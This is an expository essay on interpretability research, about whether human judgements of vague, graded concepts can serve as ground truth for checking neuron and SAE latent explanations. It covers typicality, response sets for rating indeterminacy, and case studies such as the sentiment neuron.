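A yes-or-no question can also hide that a rater finds both answers reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study rating tasks they call indeterminate, in which more than one answer can be correct. They compare forced choice, where a rater must pick one option, with response sets, where a rater selects every option that seems reasonable.

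Suppose that in each of two populations, 60% of people answer "yes" when forced to choose between "yes" and "no" on whether chess is a sport. In the first, 60% think only "yes" is reasonable and 40% think only "no" is. In the second, 20% think only "yes" is reasonable, and the other 80% find both answers reasonable and toss a coin. If people could instead give a response set, meaning every answer they find reasonable, 60% of the first population would include "yes", compared with everyone in the second.

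Guerdan and colleagues describe two steps between a rater's opinion and their recorded answer. First, slips can make the set of answers a rater reports differ from the set they would accept on careful reflection. A forced choice then reduces the reported set to one answer. They prove that even without slips, nobody can recover these sets from forced choices unless the options already cover every case. Adding "maybe" to "yes" and "no" would cover every case, provided raters are told to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

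In their simulations, forced choice did more harm than slips when researchers chose between automatic raters, even with a slip rate of 30%. Slips still had a large effect on estimates of how common a property is. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues mention this kind of rating as a possible improvement to their validation study.

Researchers can remove some indeterminacy by asking a better question. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where context is missing, from vagueness, where the concept itself is poorly defined. The neuron explanation "bat" is ambiguous, and a researcher can fix it by writing "bat (the animal)". "Furniture" is vague, and rewording it won't settle whether a lamp counts unless the researcher stipulates a boundary, in which case the label no longer matches what people mean by the word.

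### Recognising careless answers

A researcher can include some pictures that clearly show the concept and some that clearly don't, then ask the same raters about all of them again a few weeks later. Raters who change their answers only on borderline items, as McCloskey and Glucksberg's students mostly did, are probably not being careless.

A second check is to give raters more time or training. If their disagreement disappears, it was probably error, as much of it was in the validation study. This check can mislead when the raters are experts, because they may agree by applying a technical definition that other people don't use. Zoologists would all agree that a whale is not a fish, so a neuron that matches everyday usage would score lower for responding to whales.

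Response sets and written reasons can help explain the remaining disagreement. A rater who accepts both answers finds the item borderline, while two raters who each accept only one, and stand by their reasons later, probably have different concepts or different information. Collecting these responses takes more than one second per picture, so it may be enough to collect them for the disputed items. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) evaluates models separately on items where raters agree and items where they disagree, using measures that preserve the spread of labels for the disputed items. The same division would show whether an explanation fails on clear cases, which counts against it, or only on disputed ones, which may not.

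### A model in place of the raters

A language model or an image-text model can label every input cheaply, without the lapses in attention that human raters have. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues found that using SigLIP alone gave only about 15% more error than their human study. But they measured error against ImageNet's yes-or-no labels, for classes they had picked partly for clarity. The result is good evidence that SigLIP can recognise clear cases, but it doesn't show how SigLIP labels borderline ones.

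Models can also be inconsistent. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, 

published in 2025, language models scored the quality of each response ten times, at a setting that lets chance affect the output. At least one score in five differed from the same model's most frequent score. A researcher can turn the randomness off and get the same score every time, but this only hides the wavering. Nor is there any reason to expect one model's random variation to reproduce the differences that Marti and colleagues found between people.

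Checking the model against people raises the original problem again, because someone has to decide which human answers count as correct. Guerdan and colleagues show how much that decision can affect the results, using online comments rated for toxicity. The dataset combines "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one answer, so they had to assume how many of the people who gave it would also have accepted "toxic" as reasonable. If none would, Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the same decision as people on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. If 40% would, the same recorded human answers gave 42% for Sonnet and 100% for Mistral Small. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the final version of the work, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. It reports that choosing a judge by forced-choice ratings, where people pick one answer, led to results up to 31% worse than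 choosing by response sets, where people pick every answer they find reasonable.

Using a model to choose inputs is safer than using it to help set their labels. The crowd study used SigLIP for both. Poor choices of pictures could waste money but could not bias the scores much, because the weights correct for how the pictures were chosen. For concepts that SigLIP recognised almost perfectly, guided sampling cut the average error in the estimated correlation from 68% to 9%. For concepts it could hardly recognise, the error was 27% with or without guidance. When SigLIP is used as a prior, its estimates directly affect the concept vector. If two of three raters say "yes", the label is 0.15 with the 5% prior, 0.83 with a SigLIP estimate of 0.6, and 0.03 with a SigLIP estimate of 0.01. With so few raters, SigLIP's estimate for a borderline picture can easily outweigh their answers.

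## Do machine features share the graded structure of human concepts?

A feature's activations come in degrees, and so do people's judgements of how well an item fits a category, but the two may be unrelated. A feature labelled "birds" might respond more to robins than to penguins because robins are better examples, or only because robins appear more often in text about birds. Two recent studies looked for human typicality inside language models and found little. But their measures leave this result uncertain, and neither study examined how strongly single features respond.

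### Categories without typicality

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, digitised the ratings from two of Rosch's studies and from McCloskey and Glucksberg's, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. They compared these ratings with the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words) of more than 40 language models. They had to leave out closed models such as Claude and GPT-5, whose embeddings they couldn't access.

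A word's static embedding, the list of numbers that enters the first layer, is the same in every sentence, but later layers adjust it to the context. Shani and colleagues therefore also put each word into the sentence "This is a …" and recorded its embedding at every layer. They then used the k-means algorithm to group items with similar embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories.

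To compare the clusters with the human categories, they used adjusted mutual information (AMI):

AMI = (I − E) / (H − E)

I is how much we learn about an item's human category from its cluster, E is the average of I for random clusters of the same sizes, and H is an upper limit on I. A perfect match scores 1 and random sorting scores about 0, but even a fairly good match can score low. If four birds and four tools are sorted into two clusters of four, each with one misplaced item, the AMI is only 0.08.

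At each model's best layer, the AMI was about 0.55 on average, far above chance. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Choosing the layer by its fit with the human categories inflates these results a little. The figures for static embeddings are less clear, because the paper's text gives an average of about 0.45 but most of the values in its detailed results are below 0.15. Good recovery of the categories therefore seems to depend on context.

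For typicality, Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between an item's embedding and that of its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird". It is highest when the two embeddings point in the same direction. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between these similarities and the human ratings. These are some of their results for static embeddings:

| Model | Rosch, 48 items | Rosch, 552 items | McCloskey and Glucksberg, 449 items |
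|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Most of the models that generate text, such as Gemma and Llama, have typicality correlations below 0.2. The 0.38 that the paper highlights for BERT comes from the smallest dataset, which has only 48 items, so the plausible range is roughly 0.1 to 0.6. Word2Vec, a 2013 method that gives each word a single vector based on the words around it, has higher correlations than BERT on all three datasets. At the layer where BERT sorts items into categories best, its correlations fall to between −0.12 and 0.15.

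Shani and colleagues explain the gap by compression. Their score for a set of clusters is the number of bits needed to identify an item's cluster plus the average squared distance between items and the centre of their cluster. The models' clusters score better than the human categories, and they take this as a sign that models favour compact groups over nuance. But k-means chooses the models' clusters to keep those distances small, and the distances are measured in the model's own embeddings. The clusters would almost certainly score better than the human categories even if the model graded category members exactly as people do.

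### Is a category's name a good stand-in for its centre?

The weak correlations are more serious evidence, but they depend on what an item's similarity to a category's name can measure. A name's embedding reflects everything the word is used for. "Bird" appears in "bird flu" and "early bird", and people tend to say "chair" when they point at a chair and "furniture" when they talk about a removal van. In prototype theory, typicality is closeness to a summary of the members, and there's no guarantee that the name's embedding sits where that summary would be. (The captions of the paper's result tables do describe similarity to a centre, so it isn't entirely clear which measure produced the numbers.)

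Combining categories may have lowered the correlations too. The paper gives one correlation per dataset, and its significance levels are consistent with calculating each correlation across all the items in a dataset. Suppose three birds have similarities of 0.63, 0.62 and 0.61 to "bird", and three pieces of furniture have similarities of 0.33, 0.32 and 0.31 to "furniture". Both sets are in order of typicality and have the same typicality ratings. The Spearman correlation is 1 within each category but 0.48 across all six items.

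An older study shows how much the measure could matter. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, showed online workers photographs of three objects and asked which was the odd one out. From about 1.45 million such choices among 1,854 objects, they fitted a list of numbers for each object, none of them negative and most of them close to zero. The similarity S of two objects is the sum of the products of their numbers, and the chance that people group objects 1 and 2 together, leaving out object 3, is

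P(1 and 2) = exp(S₁₂) / [exp(S₁₂) + exp(S₁₃) + exp(S₂₃)]

The model needed 49 numbers, or dimensions, to describe each object. Many dimensions are easy to name, such as "animal", "made of metal" or "red". The model predicted 64% of new choices. The best possible score was about 67%, because people don't always agree.

To test whether the lists captured typicality, Zheng and colleagues averaged them across all the objects in a category and measured how similar each object was to this average. In nine categories, the median correlation between this similarity and typicality ratings was 0.55. The correlation was highest for weapons (0.69) and vehicles (0.67), but it was −0.14 for animals. Even a representation fitted directly to human judgements can therefore fail to capture typicality in a familiar category, so a low correlation for one category is weak evidence that a model represents it differently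 from people.

These dimensions came from people, so the 0.55 isn't evidence about the inside of a language model. But Zheng and colleagues ran the same test on two sets of vectors derived from text and got 0.52 and 0.56. One set was built from Word2Vec, which Shani and colleagues scored at 0.35 to 0.44. The items and ratings also differed, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to comparing items with a category's average and treating categories separately. Text evidently carries a fair amount of information about typicality, though. The modern models may have it too, in a form that measuring similarity to a category's name doesn't detect.

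### Comparing sets of active latents

Researchers train SAEs to split a model's activations into parts that people can understand, so the latents might match human categories better than raw embeddings do. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated the tests with SAEs for eight models, from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 3 27B. They measured the similarity of two words as the intersection over union (IoU) of their sets of active latents, ignoring how active each latent was.

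The sets carry some meaning. When Bolik and colleagues grouped snippets of ordinary text by shared latents, one group was about political conferences and another about mathematical proofs. The sets also partly recovered human categories. For the smallest Gemma model, the best AMI was between 0.38 and 0.46 depending on the SAE, compared with 0.47 for the model's ordinary activations. The gap was wider for Llama 3.1 8B (0.30 against 0.43). In the three largest Gemma models, at least one SAE did slightly better than the ordinary activations.

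The results for typicality were weaker. Bolik and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for each category, and the values scattered around zero in all the models. Some scatter is unavoidable, because Rosch's oldest dataset has only six items per category, and with six items a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, arises by chance about 30% of the time. But if the measure tracked typicality well, chance alone shouldn't leave so many categories near zero.

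The measure could miss typicality even if the latents contained it. In an invented example, the word "bird" activates two latents, "bird" and "feathers". "Robin" activates both, along with "red breast", "garden" and "song". "Penguin" activates both, along with "ice". The IoU with "bird" is 2/5 for "robin" and 2/3 for "penguin", so the penguin is rated the more typical bird. "Robin" scores lower because it activates more latents that "bird" doesn't. The scores would be the same even if the "bird" latent responded twice as strongly to "robin" as to "penguin", because the measure doesn't take activation strength into account.

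Ignoring strength can't be the only reason the correlations with human typicality were weak, though. They were also weak, and varied around zero, when Bolik and colleagues used cosine similarity on the models' ordinary embeddings, which keep all the magnitudes. Both versions of the test have the weakness of comparing items with the category's name.

### The yellow shovel

Bolik and colleagues also tested something more basic than typicality. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so "yellow shovel" should keep the latents that "shovel" activates and add some for "yellow". They wrote 200 series of phrases in which a noun gains up to five adjectives for properties such as colour, size and condition. For each phrase, they recorded the latents active on the noun and calculated what share of the original latents had gone:

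lost share = (latents active on the plain noun but not on the noun with adjectives) / (latents active on the plain noun)

If "shovel" alone activates 50 latents and 30 of them stay active in "yellow shovel", the lost share is 40%. In the experiment, this share was typically between 20% and 60%. It rose with the number of adjectives, though the first adjective caused the largest loss, and was generally higher in later layers. Some SAEs allow only a fixed number of active latents, so each new one must replace an old one, but the losses were also large in SAEs without this limit.

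Counting latents as on or off may make the change look more abrupt than it was. An SAE calculates a value for each latent and sets it to zero if it is too low. In the smallest Gemma model, many of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer. About 80% of these had values close to zero on the noun itself, and few had strongly negative ones, so some may have fallen just below the cut-off. However, Bolik and colleagues looked only at the values after the loss, which don't show how far each latent fell. In Mistral-7B, by contrast, nearly all the lost latents that had been active earlier had clearly negative values.

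The cause is unclear. Directions in a model's activation space overlap slightly, so adding "yellow" may disturb unrelated latents. Bolik and colleagues simulated this by adding random latent directions to the activations, which produced similar losses in some layers but didn't reproduce the rise in later ones. A specific latent may also fire in place of a general one, but SAEs designed to prevent this lost latents in much the same way as other SAEs.

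Bolik and colleagues assumed, without testing it with people, that the human concept of a shovel stays the same when these adjectives are added. That is plausible for "yellow" but less so for an adjective like "broken". When people combine concepts, they seem to drop properties that conflict, as in Hampton's account of pet fish, so they may also drop some of a shovel's properties when they think of a broken one. But this is unlikely to account for half the latents. If a latent labelled "shovels" doesn't activate for a yellow shovel, borderline cases don't explain the mismatch with the human category, because people don't find yellow shovels hard to classify.

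### Why a response might grow with typicality

There is a theoretical reason to expect at least some features to follow typicality. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) analysed a network simple enough to solve exactly, with one hidden layer and no nonlinear functions. Given an item, such as a canary, the network learns to predict its properties, such as "can fly".

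The solution starts from the table of items and properties on which the network trains. Mathematically, any such table is a sum of patterns. Each pattern has a strength s, a list v with one number per item, and a list u with one number per property. The network learns the strongest patterns first. After training, each pattern corresponds to a direction in the hidden layer, and item i sits along this direction at a position proportional to vᵢ. Saxe and colleagues define the item's typicality as this number. It obeys

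vᵢ = (1 / (P·s)) × (sum of u over the properties that item i has)

where P is the number of items. An item is therefore typical if it has the properties with high weights in u, and u acts as the prototype. Each property's weight in u is in turn an average over the items, weighted by their typicality.

We can apply this to Rosch and Mervis's four-member category, whose members have the attributes AB, BC, CD and DE. The strongest pattern gives BC and CD a typicality of 0.60 and AB and DE a typicality of 0.37, the order Rosch and Mervis predicted from family resemblance. The prototype weights C at 0.63, B and D at 0.51, and A and E at 0.20.

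In a world of birds and fish, one pattern separates the two. The most typical birds lie at one end of the pattern's direction and the most typical fish at the other, with a rose near the middle. A bird that shares properties with fish lies closer to the middle, which fits Rosch and Mervis's finding that overlap with a contrasting category lowers typicality. The network also responds more strongly to items further from the middle. If real models worked like this, a "birds" feature would activate more strongly for more typical birds.

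Real models differ from this one in important ways. They are nonlinear, and language models are trained to predict text instead of a table of properties. Saxe and colleagues didn't compare their measure with human ratings in this analysis. The theory also doesn't determine which features to look at, because the hidden layer can be rotated arbitrarily without changing what the network does. No single neuron has to line up with the bird-fish direction.

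### What do weak activations mean?

If a feature tracks typicality, its weak activations should come from less typical examples of the concept. Weak activations could also come from a second concept or from noise.

Templeton and colleagues took about 1,000 activations of each of four easily interpreted latents and compared the strength of each activation with their rating of how well the passage fitted the latent's description. The passages with the strongest activations all fitted well, and the fit became looser as activations weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, responds weakly to other monuments, similar bridges and tourist attractions.

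A latent's activation strength may vary for several reasons. The latent may respond most to central examples of a concept and less to related ideas, or its strength may reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present. The SAE may also have separated the concepts badly, overlapping directions may interfere with each other, or the latent's description may be slightly wrong.

The ratings can't show whether any of the latents responds more strongly to more typical examples of a concept. For a latent described as "birds", passages about robins and penguins would both fit perfectly, so a stronger response to robins wouldn't affect the ratings. The Golden Gate Bridge is a single thing rather than a category, so weak activations on other San Francisco landmarks reflect their association with the bridge, not how typical they are.

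The latent for transport infrastructure is a better case, because its concept has many members. Trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges activate it strongly, but so do wormholes, which most people would surely consider a very odd example. It activates weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. These few examples suggest, but can't establish, that the latent tracks the idea of a passage through something more closely than it tracks typicality.

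Some weak activations are probably noise. Templeton and colleagues report that setting very small activations to zero can make latents more specific without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse. Similarly, when Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of neurons on each token in the parts of one model they tested, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%.

That model may be unusually sparse. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token. The largest needed 21.5%, which was still about twenty times as many neurons. A weak activation may also be meaningful even if it has little effect on prediction error. For example, a penguin could activate a "birds" neuron weakly and reliably even if the model hardly uses the signal.

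### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Researchers have argued most about the explanation that a neuron also responds to a second concept. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A car isn't a poor example of a cat, so graded membership in the concept "cat" doesn't explain the response to cars. If superposition explains such neurons, which concepts share a neuron is largely arbitrary, as long as they rarely interfere with each other.

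Cammarata now argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread this evidence, and that what looked like arbitrary mixing is mostly a milder pattern, which the essay calls "recursive generalization". In InceptionV1, an early image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% were.

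Even on this view, some neurons respond to more than one thing. Tigges and colleagues sort a neuron's activations into "modes" and classify neurons as having one mode, mostly one, or several. One example is a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises the result as most neurons having a single pairing of a context with a reason for firing. For a neuron like the Colorado one, the explanation "Colorado" would be right about most activations, but a researcher would be wrong to treat the rest as borderline cases.

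Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one concept over all its inputs, because a neuron could respond to cats in one picture and cars in another without ever adding both together. The result also depends on judging neurons by their output. Their "John" neuron has one concept when judged by its output but seems to have two when judged by its inputs, and someone who sees only the inputs could easily mistake the weaker one for noise.

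### More direct tests

Instead of comparing embeddings, researchers can ask a model how good an example of a bird a penguin is. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) studied whether language models learn such typicality judgements from text. Answers that matched people's ratings would show that a model can produce these judgements, even if similarity to the word "bird" doesn't reveal them. They wouldn't show that any one feature carries the information. Rosch's ratings, published in 1975, may also be in the training data, so new items with new human ratings would make a fairer test.

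A researcher could test a single feature, such as a latent labelled "birds", by putting each of Rosch's 50 to 60 birds into the same sentence and comparing the latent's activations with the human ratings. Rare words and words that split into several tokens may produce weaker activations for reasons unrelated to typicality, so the comparison would have to allow for both. Adding bats, aeroplanes and other things that aren't birds would help to show whether the latent also responds to a second concept.

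The shape of the relationship between a feature's response and typicality would be as informative as the correlation. A feature that tracks typicality should respond more to a robin than to a chicken, and more to a chicken than to a penguin. A feature that tracks membership should respond about equally to all three, and its response should fall only among doubtful cases, following an S-shaped curve like the one in Hampton's threshold model. This second feature would correlate weakly with typicality among clear birds, but "birds" would still be a good explanation of it.

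## Is it coherent to treat human judgements as ground truth?

Every comparison so far between a feature and a human category treats some set of human answers as correct, whether these are yes-or-no labels or typicality ratings. For graded concepts, there is an argument that this makes no sense:

1. Labels can only be ground truth if each input has a correct label for them to record.
2. Borderline items have no correct label. Nothing about lamps, or about the word "furniture", settles whether a lamp is furniture.
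3. The lamp's label must therefore come from a convention, such as a majority vote or a cut-off.
4. So a score against these labels measures agreement with a convention, not how accurately an explanation describes a feature.

Guerdan and colleagues hold views close to the first three steps and call the choice of cut-off for "toxic" a policy decision. Someone who believes that vague words have sharp but unknown boundaries will reject step 2. But if nobody can find the boundary, researchers still have to fill in the lamp's label by convention.

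Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that every ground truth is a human construction that could have been different. One of their examples is a popular dataset that labels mushrooms "edible" or "poisonous". It counts mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous and doesn't record which ones these are. In another, researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it reached 74% accuracy. They then relabelled the same pixels with 5 broader types, and a new model reached 92%. Högberg and colleagues say that nobody can tell which set of labels is "right" without knowing what the model is for.

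These examples show that people choose which questions to ask, but the questions may still have correct answers. A patch of Mars can be correctly labelled with both one of the 14 narrow types and one of the 5 broad ones. Whether a mushroom is poisonous doesn't depend on convention, so some of the dataset's "poisonous" labels may be false. Step 2 depends on items for which the question has no answer, so the argument affects a score only to the extent that the test set contains them.

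Suppose a test set has 40 pictures that clearly show furniture, 20 borderline ones and 940 that clearly show no furniture, and a feature is active on exactly the 40 clear ones. The IoU for "furniture" is 1 if the borderline pictures count as non-members and 0.67 if they count as members. If none of the 40 pictures shows an animal, the IoU for "animal" is 0 either way. So the way borderline pictures are counted can change the order of two good explanations, but it won't give a bad one a high score. Step 4 is too strong as it stands, because most of the score may depend on labels that nobody would dispute.

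### Four replies and what they cost

The simplest reply is to score only the clear cases. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) did roughly this in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, using 300 of GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons that had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's test. The researchers took each explanation to mean that the neuron activates on all the strings the explanation describes and on no others. A language model listed words and phrases that fitted the explanation and put them into sentences. It also judged whether strings that had activated the neuron fitted the explanation. The researchers then removed sentences that were wrong or ambiguous.

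On average, the neurons activated on only 64% of the strings that fitted their explanations, and only 50% of the strings that activated them fitted those explanations. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Thursday isn't a borderline day of the week, so the argument above doesn't justify this explanation.

Leaving out borderline items removes the cases where graded and all-or-none features differ most. In the earlier example with eight household items, people agreed completely about the chair, the table, the bicycle and the cucumber. On these four items, the graded feature A correlates with the labels at 0.99 and the abrupt feature B at 1.00, so a researcher could hardly tell them apart. Someone also has to decide which cases are clear, and people seem to be no more consistent about that than about membership.

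We could instead keep the borderline items and say that the correct label for each is a degree. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) distinguishes three types of label: a single class, a probability for each class, and a continuous distribution over the classes. A probability label expresses how strongly someone believes that an item belongs to a class. If 0.6 means "probably furniture", we are still assuming that the lamp either is or isn't furniture, so we haven't answered the argument. To answer it, we need 0.6 to mean that the lamp is furniture to that degree.

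It is then hard to say what makes 0.6 correct and 0.7 wrong. But this arbitrariness distorts the scores less than a forced yes or no does. Raising the lamp's value from 0.6 to 0.7 moves A's correlation from 0.98 to 0.97 and B's from 0.91 to 0.93. With yes-or-no labels, changing the lamp's from 1 to 0 lowers B's correlation from 1.00 to 0.77. Researchers could therefore tolerate some uncertainty about the exact degrees, as long as they don't draw conclusions from small differences in score.

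A third option is to treat the share of speakers who say "yes" as the ground truth. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for keeping the whole spread of answers because disagreement reflects real differences in how people categorise the world and "isn't noise". If 60% of people call a lamp furniture, the correct label is 0.6, and there is no need to find some hidden degree to which the lamp is furniture.

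However, the label now describes speakers rather than lamps. This may be acceptable for "furniture", since being furniture is probably little more than being counted as furniture. It is not acceptable for "poisonous". If 60% of people believed that a deadly mushroom was safe to eat, a label of 0.6 for "safe" would accurately reflect their beliefs but would be badly wrong about the mushroom.

The share of "yes" answers also depends on whom we ask. If each annotator has a separate truth, as Chew and colleagues allow, an average of 0.6 may not match anyone's view. Defending labels this way also means accepting step 4, since the share is a record of a convention.

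The last reply is that this too is true, but isn't a problem. An explanation consists of words, and words mean what their speakers use them to mean. The statement that a hall is 12 metres long relies on a convention about the metre, but the hall's length is what makes it true. In the same way, "this neuron responds to furniture" relies on a convention about the word "furniture", but the neuron's activations make it true or false. To check the statement, a researcher has to know what speakers of English count as furniture, and human judgements are the obvious evidence for that.

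This seems right, and it is the best reason for using human labels. But the explanation is then only as precise as its words. Huang and colleagues had to decide whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003. They decided that it does, and remarked that explanations "often need their own explanations". They consider vagueness, ambiguity and dependence on context substantial problems for anyone who wants to base technical decisions on such explanations. For example, if it is unclear whether lamps count as furniture, a feature's response to lamps neither confirms nor refutes the explanation "furniture".

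The other drawback is that the reply supports only one use of human judgements, as evidence of what an explanation means. Researchers also use them to establish what a feature does and to decide how good it is, and each of these uses needs its own justification.

Raters' judgements don't always settle even what an explanation means. Raters sometimes make mistakes, and a researcher can define a word differently from ordinary usage, as in "furniture, including lamps but not rugs". Raters who still apply the everyday sense would then be answering a different question. But when an explanation uses an ordinary word without comment, ordinary speakers are the right people to ask, because readers will understand the word the same way.

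### The sentiment neuron

A feature's behaviour is a fact about the network. If people say that a passage is cheerful and a "cheerful" neuron stays at zero, their judgement shows that the explanation is wrong about this passage, but it doesn't make the zero a mistake. A good match on one test set also doesn't show that the neuron follows people's judgements on other inputs.

The best-known example comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). Radford and colleagues trained a language model on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte of text, which is roughly one character. The training data had no labels marking which reviews were positive, but one of the model's 4,096 units followed sentiment closely. A single cut-off on this unit sorted IMDB film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy,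 compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

They also fixed the unit's value while the model wrote reviews. The model wrote positive reviews when the value was positive and negative ones when it was negative, although the negative reviews sometimes contained a positive sentence. Both the unit's inputs and its effects therefore support the label "sentiment", so it has more support than most explanations do.

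Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how much depends on this one neuron. These are some of their results for classifiers trained on the model's units, as percentages of reviews or sentences classified correctly:

| Units used | Film review sentences (SST) | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
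| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the neuron makes almost no difference. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the SST sentences, each with 100 randomly chosen neurons, and most of them did better than the sentiment neuron alone. These results show that someone who watched only this neuron would miss part of what the model represents about sentiment, but not that "sentiment" is a bad explanation of the neuron, since other neurons can carry the same information.

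The model's version of sentiment also differs from ours on some inputs. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST sentence, accuracy fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, which is close to guessing. Most people would not change their minds about a scathing review because of one extra word, though some might take it as sarcasm. On the much longer IMDB reviews, adding one word lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, but adding ten lowered it to 50.30%.

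This experiment used all the units together, so it can't show how much the sentiment neuron itself was affected. Radford and colleagues describe the neuron as a running estimate of the text's sentiment at the current point, so a final "Wonderful" would probably change its value. They also found that the full set of units improved little with more training examples on reviews of restaurants and other businesses. They suggest that a model trained on product reviews isn't sensitive to things like hospitality and atmosphere. A person who knows what a good review is, by contrast, doesn't need to relearn it for restaurants.

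Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, conclude that the neuron represents a machine concept that only overlaps with the human concept of sentiment. They would give it its own name so that researchers don't assume the two are the same. The evidence supports their caution, but the overlap is large. If a neuron separates positive from negative film reviews more than nine times out of ten, "sentiment" is a useful description for film reviews, though it would be a mistake to rely on it for untested inputs.

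The later paper *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that in a range of language models, a single direction mostly captures sentiment across several tasks, and that intervening on it affects the output. This is better evidence for a general label than a high score on one dataset, but because the direction only "mostly" captures sentiment, the same kind of surprise is still possible.

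Other neurons match the category that people first see in them much less closely. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) compared the ten sentences from each of four text collections that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website asked about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described historical events. Those from novels described people taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets.

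The 25 neurons studied averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections of text. Two annotators independently found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. So the annotators were probably right that the ten sentences they saw had something in common, but they would have been wrong to conclude that the neuron detects it, because part of the pattern came from the collection of text.

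Human judgements alone can't establish what a feature does. They provide a hypothesis, and the feature's activations on varied inputs are the evidence for or against it.

### When the concept is "known"

The neurons in an image classifier's last layer seem to be an exception. Each corresponds to one class, and training adjusts the network so that the "harp" neuron responds most when annotators have labelled a picture "harp". Oikarinen and colleagues could therefore treat the correct labels of these neurons as known when they compared metrics.

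In this case, researchers know what the network was trained to detect, but the network may not do this accurately. The first Mars model assigned the wrong terrain type to about a quarter of the surface it was tested on. For that quarter, its "known" concepts would be poor descriptions of what its output neurons do.

A network can also learn its labels perfectly without learning the concept they name. If a classifier learned the mushroom labels perfectly, its "poisonous" neuron would respond to all mushrooms known to be poisonous and all those of unknown edibility. The explanation "poisonous" would get a perfect score against the dataset, but the accurate description would be "poisonous or of unknown edibility". A researcher who had only the dataset could not discover this, because it gives both groups the same label.

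These neurons are still suitable for comparing metrics, because "harp" only has to describe the neuron better than "violin" and the other candidates do, and in a reasonably accurate classifier it will. But a metric's success on these neurons is weaker evidence of how well it will work on features in the middle of a network. Nobody trained those features to match a human label, so there is no particular word they should match, and the best available explanation may be a poor one.

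### Marking features down for mixing things

Researchers who use human judgements as a standard of quality ask whether a feature groups inputs in a way that makes sense to people. Some state this standard explicitly in their instructions to the language models that judge their explanations.

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write short explanations of SAE latents. The model receives only a latent's direction, which is added to its activations while it reads a fixed prompt. They took the training explanations from Neuronpedia, a public website about the features of language models, but many of these were unreliable. They inspected 200 latents from one SAE by hand and found no sufficiently coherent pattern in the top examples for 155 of them. Neuronpedia's explanation was accurate for only 23 of the other 45.

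They therefore used another language model to filter the explanations. In the final stage, this model gives one score from 1 to 5 for how consistent a latent's top examples are, and another for whether the explanation is specific and names a single meaning. It also checks the explanation against each example. A latent can be used for training if both scores are at least 4 and the explanation fits at least 87.5% of the examples.

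Under its instructions, the judge must give the lowest specificity mark to "an unrelated list, grab bag, or unusably broad label". It must mark down a list that combines different meanings, even when every example matches something on the list. It must also reject latents that mix unrelated meanings.

If a latent responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, as one image neuron does, an explanation naming both would be accurate, but the judge would have to reject it. By contrast, the framework of Oikarinen and colleagues counts "water OR river" as a single concept, so an explanation that joins cats and cars could get a perfect score. The two methods disagree because the framework tests only whether an explanation predicts the activations, while the judge must also decide whether the things it joins belong together.

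Accurate explanations can also fail for being too broad. In the first stage of filtering, an explanation needs at least 3 for specificity to pass, but the judge can give a label like "sentence endings" at most 2 unless the label names a more concrete role. A latent that does respond to the ends of all kinds of sentences would therefore probably be excluded.

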